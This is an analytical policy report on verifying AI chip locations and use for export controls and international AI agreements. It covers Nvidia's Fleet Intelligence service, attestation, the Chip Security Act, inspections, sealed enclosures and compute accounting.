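If chip 4471 is an H100, it can sign an attestation report, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use this feature. The regulator would have to rely on the software agent's report that the chip was there, without a signature from the chip itself. This is a considerable gap because older chips are a large part of the known smuggling trade. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, that traced $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and Ada Lovelace GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence wouldn't run a signed check on any of those chips.

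### Where the location comes from

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to locate its chips. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The feature was to start with Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking into supporting Hopper and Ampere.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Reuters described the service as roughly as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which usually gets the country right but often gets the city wrong. That might be good enough for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but it would be of little use for one in Gdansk, which is 65 km from the Russian border.

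The news aggregator Briefly, a weak source, carried a description in which the service compares response times with a table of expected values. If the description is correct, Nvidia estimates a location from typical network delays instead of calculating a distance bound, and an owner with a fast private connection could make a chip seem nearer than it is.

The documents Nvidia has published since then describe the service differently. The May 2026 account does not describe any timing of replies. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer creates compute zones, for example for a data centre, a state or a country, and assigns each machine to one. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page from a later version of the guide, explains that the agent now passes the service the zone that the administrator entered, and that the dashboard displays "Unassigned" if nobody has entered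 one.

A compute zone can show where a GPU is operating only if the administrator has entered the right place. Press reports have sometimes missed this. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the data could pinpoint where each GPU was operating.

Nvidia may also be measuring delays without showing them on the dashboard, or may plan to do so for government audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the November announcement gave neither a timetable nor the exact method for checking locations, so it is unclear how many of the 100,000 GPUs have a measured location and how many have only a typed-in address.

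If Nvidia does use delays, it also matters which message it times. According to Nvidia's configuration guide, the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that many companies use to control their internet connections. A server that timed only the connection might measure the distance to the proxy rather than to the GPU. Timing the GPU's signed answer to a fresh nonce would avoid this, because the proxy doesn't have the GPU's key.

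### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia described the software as "opt-in" when it announced it in December 2025, and emphasised that customers would install and manage it themselves. The software became generally available in May 2026, for free. Jacobs thought a voluntary tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to take part.

Nvidia then began to remove that choice. Tom's Hardware reports that in November 2026 Nvidia required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. This was a strong incentive because partners get preferred access to scarce chips. But Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States generally.

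According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. It could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that did not comply. That would worry a growing cloud company, but not a shell company that had already bought the chips it wanted.

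A shell company may never come under the requirement, because it does not need to run a data centre or install any software. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains that smugglers usually re-export chips through a shell company or distributor in a country where the import was legal. They relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

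The requirement should therefore make it harder for a working cloud company to secretly sell GPUs from its racks. It will do less to stop smugglers from diverting chips before they are installed. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covered in total. Some of the covered GPUs probably belong to American companies, since Lambda, a US cloud company, was an early user.

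### What the evidence supports

The table compares the service with the six conclusions that a regulator might want to draw.

| Conclusion | Evidence from Fleet Intelligence | What the regulator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| This key answered | A signed report from Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | A signature from older GPUs |
| This chip answered | Nvidia's certificate for the key | Assurance from anyone but Nvidia that no copy exists |
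| Its clock is right | None, although Nvidia's servers can record when a report arrives | A signed reading from a trusted clock |
| It is within a given distance | Possibly delay measurements | The method, the landmarks and the error rates |
| This computation ran on it | The agent's readings of utilisation and power | A signature on those readings and a record of the program |
| This party operates it | The Nvidia account that enrolled the server | The identity of whoever is behind the account |

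The account name is limited evidence because Nvidia offers the service to owners, operators and cloud tenants, and the account could belong to any of them.

The agent has little protection against its host. Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can check what the agent collects, which helps honest companies worried about privacy. But the administrator has full control of the server and could run a modified agent that reports false readings. The GPU's signature would expose a change to the signed measurements, but not to the utilisation figures or the compute zone.

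The administrator can also stop the agent or unenrol the server, and Nvidia then receives nothing more from it. The manual suggests unenrolling when a machine is retired, the customer changes services, or the server has authentication problems. These are ordinary events, and neither the manual nor the May account describes what Nvidia does when a server stops reporting.

Some GPUs will stop reporting even if every customer is honest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, about 450 of the 100,000 GPUs would disappear from the dashboard annually because they had broken. Treating every disappearance as suspected smuggling would be wasteful, but ignoring disappearances would let smugglers claim that their missing GPUs had broken. Nvidia could ask customers to return broken GPUs, or at least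 to provide some proof that they exist.

Neither document gives a false-alarm rate for the daily integrity check. A GPU fails the check if its configuration has been tampered with or is out of date, so a failure may only mean that an administrator has postponed an update. If one GPU in 10,000 failed each day for an innocent reason, a fleet of 100,000 would produce ten false alarms a day. Nvidia could handle ten enquiries a day, but BIS might struggle to do so on top of its other work.

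According to version 1.1 of the guide, customers choose how long the service keeps their data, and the default is 365 days. A regulator who began investigating a suspicious move eighteen months later might find the relevant readings gone, unless Nvidia kept a separate copy.

### The maker as verifier

Nvidia makes the GPUs, certifies their keys, approves their firmware and runs the service that verifies their attestation reports. It also sells GPUs to the companies being inspected. BIS would rely on one company for nearly all its technical evidence.

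BIS could do part of the verification itself. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation tool describes a mode in which the user chooses the nonce and checks the evidence locally. If BIS used this mode, it would not have to trust Nvidia to report the results honestly, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the approved values, the revocation list and the keys.

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, shows why honest reporting matters. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* gives the date as June 2025. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

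Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying. He replied that his statements had been truthful, that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, and that he had learned of the "no sell" decision only later. Nvidia has still not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times, but Nvidia and the Justice Department are both investigating.

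The "no sell" decision and the statement about diversion do not strictly contradict each other, because a blocked inspection does not prove smuggling. But a regulator would want to hear about a blocked inspection immediately, while a company selling chips has reasons to wait for proof. Huang's later claim to have counted all of Megaspeed's GPUs is hard to assess without knowing whether Nvidia eventually gained access to everything it had been unable to inspect.

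Huang also said he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. An independent auditor would normally have to disclose such a connection to a company it was inspecting.

KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives had questioned Huang and Teter in private earlier that week and doubted afterwards that Nvidia's compliance was rigorous. Representative Brian Mast compared its controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games. Huang told the Senate that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, and that the company was strengthening its preparations.

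The changes Nvidia announced on 30 November include a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. This may well improve Nvidia's checks on its customers, but the verifier will still work for the company selling the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. AI Frontiers lists Representatives Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, from both parties, as sponsors of the House version. The original bill allowed 180 days for implementation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House version unanimously in March 2026.

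The bill's wording has changed. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for "mechanisms that implement location verification", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by someone without legal training, quotes the March committee version, which requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". This mechanism must give the government a dependable way to tell if smugglers have taken a chip to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

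A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections also count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the main options as inspections, company attestations and signals a GPU sends to indicate its location. In Rehman's reading, any one of these would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose which.

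That choice would determine how much the law added to what Nvidia already does. If the department accepted a company's own statement, Fleet Intelligence might comply with little change, even where the location was only a label. If it required a timed and signed reply, Nvidia would have to extend its signed checks to Hopper and explain how it measured delays. The bill also limits the duty to "the maximum extent practicable", so manufacturers could argue that a stricter method was impractical.

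Another provision addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Chip makers would have to report credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Commerce Department's detailed rules would probably determine whether a blocked inspection counts as "credible information".

In November 2026, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip security bills for inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so inclusion would greatly improve the Chip Security Act's chances. The act was not yet law at the time of the Senate hearing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren's claim that Huang had successfully lobbied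 against chip-export provisions in the previous year's defence bill. She said she and others were working to pass "those bills this year".

### The dispute over compulsory tracking

The sponsors argue that China depends heavily on American chips and obtains many of them illegally. Moolenaar points out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports location verification. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

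Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia had already acknowledged in 2025 that it could build a system to transmit limited location data, and it demonstrated one later that year. "Infeasible" therefore looks too strong. It is fairer to call the system untested, because Nvidia's May account includes no trial in which an owner tried to deceive the service.

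IAPS researchers think a delay-based system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald, who mention a rudimentary prototype on H100s, estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the network budget covers 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, several times the running cost of a basic server. IAPS also estimates that implementation could take as little as six months. Critics of the original deadline replied that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but a firmware update would not require a new design.

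Nvidia has said that its GPUs contain no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely), and it considers both a bad idea. Its main public concern is that foreign customers will not buy chips they suspect the US government can access or control. If those customers turned to Huawei, the United States would lose the sales and the ability to monitor the chips.

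Supporters of the bill answer that a landmark can time a signed reply without being able to disable the chip or read its data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that the method would not reveal the chip's exact location. This is a good answer to the objection about kill switches. However, the bill would also direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, so customers may reasonably wonder what would come next.

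Burga's point about privacy doesn't apply to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which collects much more than a delay measurement. It records how busy each GPU is, how much power it uses and when it fails. A foreign cloud company might like the service Nvidia now requires less than a compulsory system that sent only signed replies.

China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies that they could. It can point out that the agent only reads data and that anyone can inspect its source code. This is reasonable evidence about the agent, but the regulator's question also concerns the GPU. Only Nvidia can sign the GPU's firmware, and it has not fully published the GPU's design. An independent review of the firmware would be more convincing to a Chinese buyer than another denial.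 It would also help BIS, which has to trust the same firmware when it relies on a signed report.

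## Additional measures for export controls and international agreements

Suppose the regulator challenges all 2,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur on the same morning, and 1,940 of them answer correctly and on time. The other 60 may be broken, switched off, still in a warehouse, or in Shenzhen. The regulator can't tell these cases apart from timing, because a chip without power can't sign a response.

### Deadlines for silent chips

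The regulator could start by setting deadlines in the licence, for example by requiring every chip to answer its first challenge within 30 days of export and at least one a week after that. An owner who wanted to store, resell or scrap a chip would have to report this first. An undated IAPS outline of a location system includes similar reporting duties for chips that are legitimately offline.

If a licence sets a deadline for responding, failing to respond in time without an explanation is a breach, even if nobody can prove smuggling. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for treaties. Under nuclear non-proliferation rules, other states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation.

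Until the first reply arrives, the regulator can check only paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse records. They consider this a weak check because owners can forge documents. A shell company could also sell its chips and dissolve before the day-30 deadline. The deadline would then mainly help the regulator stop the same people's next shipment.

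If chips needed licences that expire, a smuggled chip that did not report would be suspicious and would also become useless once its licence expired. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a firmware update might add such licences to existing chips. An attacker with physical access to the chip might get around the update, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature.

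### Random return requests

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. BIS could lend the owner spare chips in the meantime.

The formula for sampling computing records, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip, where *p* is the fraction of chips missing. If 5 per cent are missing, 59 requests have a 1 − 0.95^59 chance of including one, or just over 95 per cent. The formula assumes a very large fleet. At a single site, the regulator can avoid asking for the same chip twice, so slightly fewer requests are enough.

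| Share missing | Requests for a 95 per cent chance, very large fleet | Missing chips out of 2,000 | Requests for a 95 per cent chance, 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 | 100 | 58 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 20 | 277 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 2 | 1,553 |

Sampling is therefore likely to detect large diversions but very unlikely to detect the theft of two chips. The regulator can also spread the requests over time. Five requests a month would give it about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 missing chips in the first month, and about a 79 per cent chance within six months.

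Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the work of replacing failed chips. That seems too optimistic for one site with 2,000 chips, where about nine fail and are replaced each year and 59 return requests would be more than six times that number. Their estimate is more plausible for a fleet of 100,000, where ordinary replacements would far outnumber the requests. But a sample of 59 from the whole fleet would probably include only one or two chips from the site near Kuala Lumpur, so BIS would learn little about that site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, partly because embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

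A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might bring one chip back within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from the wrong country. If the chip is supposed to be running, the regulator could also demand a timed reply within minutes of the request. If the owner has put chip 4471's label on a different chip, embassy staff could detect the swap by powering up the chip and having it sign a nonce.

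### Inspections and dummy servers

A visit lets the regulator check many chips without moving them, but owners can stage what the inspector sees. A 2026 indictment in New York accuses an executive, a senior employee and a third man affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegations, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

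An inspector who only counted machines and read labels could accept such replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of the company's representatives against a list submitted in advance, testing whether equipment works, and looking for signs of tampering on the labels. Their strongest check is to have a powered-on chip attest, which takes more time.

The inspector could connect a laptop to a server, send each GPU a fresh nonce and check the signatures against the keys on the licence. An empty case couldn't produce a signature, and although a more elaborate dummy might relay the nonce to the real chip in Shenzhen, an inspector in the room can first unplug the server from the building's network. Each key counts only once, so the owner gains nothing by moving the same working server from room to room ahead of the inspector.

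The inspector can test a sample of the chips rather than all of them, using the same arithmetic as for returns. Checking 59 machines gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a 5 per cent diversion, provided that every check of a dummy exposes it. If reading labels exposed only half the dummies, the inspector would need to check 119 machines for the same chance.

Video inspections cost less than in-person ones. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct staff as they carry a camera through the building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking the staff to hold up a code that the auditor has just chosen, which serves the same purpose as a nonce. To guard against software that generates a false video feed in real time, they would have each camera sign its footage and would place each camera in view of another. Attestation is less convincing over video than in person, because the auditor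 can't be sure that the staff have unplugged every connection.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They would therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports and suspicious results.

### Sealed enclosures

Attestation during a visit fails if the owner has already extracted the keys, because a dummy server could contain a small computer that signs with the copies. The regulator would need to prevent extraction or at least detect it. Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds of enclosure that could help.

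A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether somebody has opened it. It can use techniques from nuclear monitoring, such as seals, and probably needs no battery. It suits a regulator who can visit and doesn't have to stop misuse immediately. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would have to open and reseal a large share of the chips without leaving traces on any that the inspector might examine.

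A tamper-responding enclosure, like the battery-powered one suggested for a chip's clock, acts on its own when it detects tampering. For example, a sensor measures the electrical properties of a conducting mesh in the walls. If someone drills through the mesh, the enclosure deletes the chip's keys or destroys the chip, perhaps by discharging capacitors into it. This kind of enclosure is suited to a state that doesn't mind being caught, but a false alarm could destroy an expensive GPU.

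Another option is to derive the chip's key from the mesh, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, and a fast attack might succeed in that time.

Heat makes all these designs harder to build. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out of the enclosure, and any opening is a possible way in for an attacker. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but one break-in would then expose many GPUs, and technicians could not replace a failed GPU without breaking the seal.

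### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design combines the enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small and preferably open-source processor that monitors the AI chip. It checks the chip's work against agreed rules and signs a certificate of the result. A company could then prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. The design also calls for accurate timekeeping, so the certificate could include a date.

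In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read, so the verifier needs to trust the AI chip less. Data must be encrypted to protect it between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic over its fastest links to other GPUs would take about 3 per cent of its computing power.

In April 2025, flexHEG's proponents wanted it to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. A prototype that measured power use already existed, but the full system did not. A year later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as needing research and development. He cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently wide deployment.

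The enclosures are closer to existing products. In April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They can't say how much this would cost per device, the figure a regulator would most need.

Building flexHEG into new chips would leave the old ones unprotected for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A retrofit could be faster. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. The most promising place for it is the network card, which server owners can already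 replace with another company's product. However, it might be easier for an attacker to disconnect an added part from the GPU.

If someone extracted the key from one of the 2,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur last year, such as chip 4471, sealing that chip today would not make the key secret again. The regulator would have to treat the GPU's original key as possibly copied, and the new enclosure would need its own key, created when the inspectors close it.

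### Hardware that rivals can both trust

A Chinese inspector has no more reason to trust an American guarantee processor than an American GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to deal with this, such as having the designers publish the processor's design so that each side could pick finished processors at random and compare scans of them with the design. If a state had hidden a flaw in 1 per cent of the processors, 299 reliable scans would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

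Another proposal is to put guarantee processors from different manufacturers on the same device and compare their outputs. With three processors and a majority vote, a dishonest manufacturer could not produce a false result alone. The processors could also be set to accept new rules only if all the agreed parties had signed them.

Each party that monitored the factory could also publish its own table of valid public keys, and anyone could compare the tables. If Nvidia later certified a key for a chip that didn't exist, the key would be missing from the other parties' tables.

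Rival states would probably each rely on their own landmarks. A state could even put one in its embassy, since the host government could delay the signals but could not make a distant chip's response arrive sooner.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a mutually verified data centre. It would analyse sensitive evidence from both countries without disclosing it, with help from special-purpose verification hardware in each country's own data centres. This solves the problem that a state won't send its models to a computer that only its rival has checked. The two countries would still have to agree on where to build the centre and who guards it.

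### Checking what the chips compute

Even a sealed and honestly made chip may be used for forbidden work. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for workloads that use thousands of chips over several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of each chip's activity | One side may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chips |
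| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | The analysis probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

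Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all of them would miss it one time in 64. The real miss rate would probably be higher, because a government that intimidates its engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. But these two layers need little new technology, so they could start well before the others.

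*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing the taps on the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, rather than next to the chips. This would need fewer devices, but they wouldn't capture the data that chips inside the data centre exchange with one another.

Inspectors could also physically limit what the chips can be used for. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow connection to everything else. Each group could answer users' questions in text, but the slow connection could not efficiently carry the much larger amounts of data needed for training across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building for this, but not to anyone's code.

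Another of their methods is compute accounting, in which the owner shows that too little computing time is left over for a violation. The 2,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur provide 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose verifiers confirm 97 per cent of this, for example by rerunning samples of the declared work. In the remaining 43,200 chip-hours, H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 6 × 10²² operations. At that rate, they would need more than 13 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

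One site's unexplained hours are therefore harmless under such a limit, but a hundred sites of this size could reach the limit in about seven weeks if they jointly trained one model. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification must also cover small data centres.

### What the measures cost

Avellar and Grunewald cite IAPS's report on location verification for their estimates of under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. But in the report's summary, the figure of less than $1 million covers setting up a software-based system and maintaining it for several years, not just the firmware.

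At the report's prices, 36 landmarks would cost at most $234,000 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald give a larger range, which matches the IAPS estimate in Transformer. That estimate is based on more landmarks and a higher price for each. The larger range is more cautious for budgeting, although renting servers from cloud companies might reduce the cost. The demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers.

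The most expensive landmark network costs $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the chips. AI Frontiers mentions a case in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or roughly $37,000 per chip. At that price, $12.5 million would buy about 340 chips.

These figures leave out inspectors, embassy storage, the computing time that owners lose when chips are away, and everything a treaty would add. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent for flexHEG, or 5 per cent if regulations required it. Nobody knows yet whether a manufacturer could stay within those limits.

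### A package for export controls

An export regulator can accept imperfect measures if they make smuggling unprofitable. For the Malaysian chips, a reasonable package would include timed and signed replies, a deadline for the first reply, a few return requests each month, and inspections with attestation when something looks wrong. Customer checks and a chip registry would support all of these measures.

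With monthly return requests, an established cloud company that sold 100 chips could expect to be caught within a year. The measures are weaker against a shell company that plans to disappear, so the regulator would want stricter checks before export and a shorter deadline for new buyers.

The United States can also rely on Nvidia to certify the keys if someone checks Nvidia's work. It could start without enclosures and add them later for the riskiest destinations. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined adversary could evade any one of their measures, but they expect the costs of evading several at once to add up.

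### A package for rival states

The United States and China could not use the same package of measures to verify an agreement with each other. Each would have to assume that the other controls the servers, employs the staff and may have designed the chips. Neither would send chips from a military data centre to its rival's embassy. They would need jointly inspected hardware, their own landmarks, sealed enclosures and a way to verify what the chips compute.

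Undeclared chips matter even more, because return requests can only cover listed chips, and 299 successful returns provide no evidence about a hidden data centre. AI Frontiers reported a CNAS estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled GPUs into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million. Working together at 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. The smuggled chips were presumably not all H100s in one place, but a small fraction of them could still exceed a strict limit.

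Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the few factories able to make them, and then monitor them. They would need access to Chinese factories too, since China is expanding its own production. Chips made before the counting began would be much harder to find, and inspectors would have to rely on sales records, declarations and intelligence.

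Satellites can help find hidden sites because large data centres give off heat. But as Ansari points out, AI training can't be distinguished from climate simulation by power use alone, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began considering a much wider range of information about each country.

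Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. These views are compatible because the five-year forecast depends on work that has mostly not happened yet. Until that work is done, an agreement could rely on the inspectors and cameras that Scher and Thiergart suggest for declared sites, but it would be weakest against undeclared ones.

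| Claim | Remote evidence | Added measure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chip answered | A signature under a certified key | A sealed enclosure with its own key, and random inspections of the seals | A state laboratory may open the enclosure undetected |
| The certificate is honest | The manufacturer's own certificate | Key tables from several parties and scans of random chips | A flaw that every party's experts miss |
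| The chip's clock is right | Signed readings, each accurate to within the round-trip time | A clock with a battery and sensors inside the enclosure | Nobody has built this for a data-centre GPU |
| The chip is outside a forbidden country | A fast signed reply to a nearby landmark | Landmarks with different operators | Sites close to a border |
| The owner still has the chips that don't answer | None | Deadlines, return requests and inspections with attestation | Diversions of a few chips, and owners that disappear |
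| The chips did only the declared work | Very little from current chips | Taps, sensors, rerun samples and compute accounting | Unexplained hours spread over many sites |
| The named company uses the chips | An account name or an operator's signature | Registries and customer checks | Hidden owners |
| There are no other chips | None | Factory monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence | Chips made before monitoring began |
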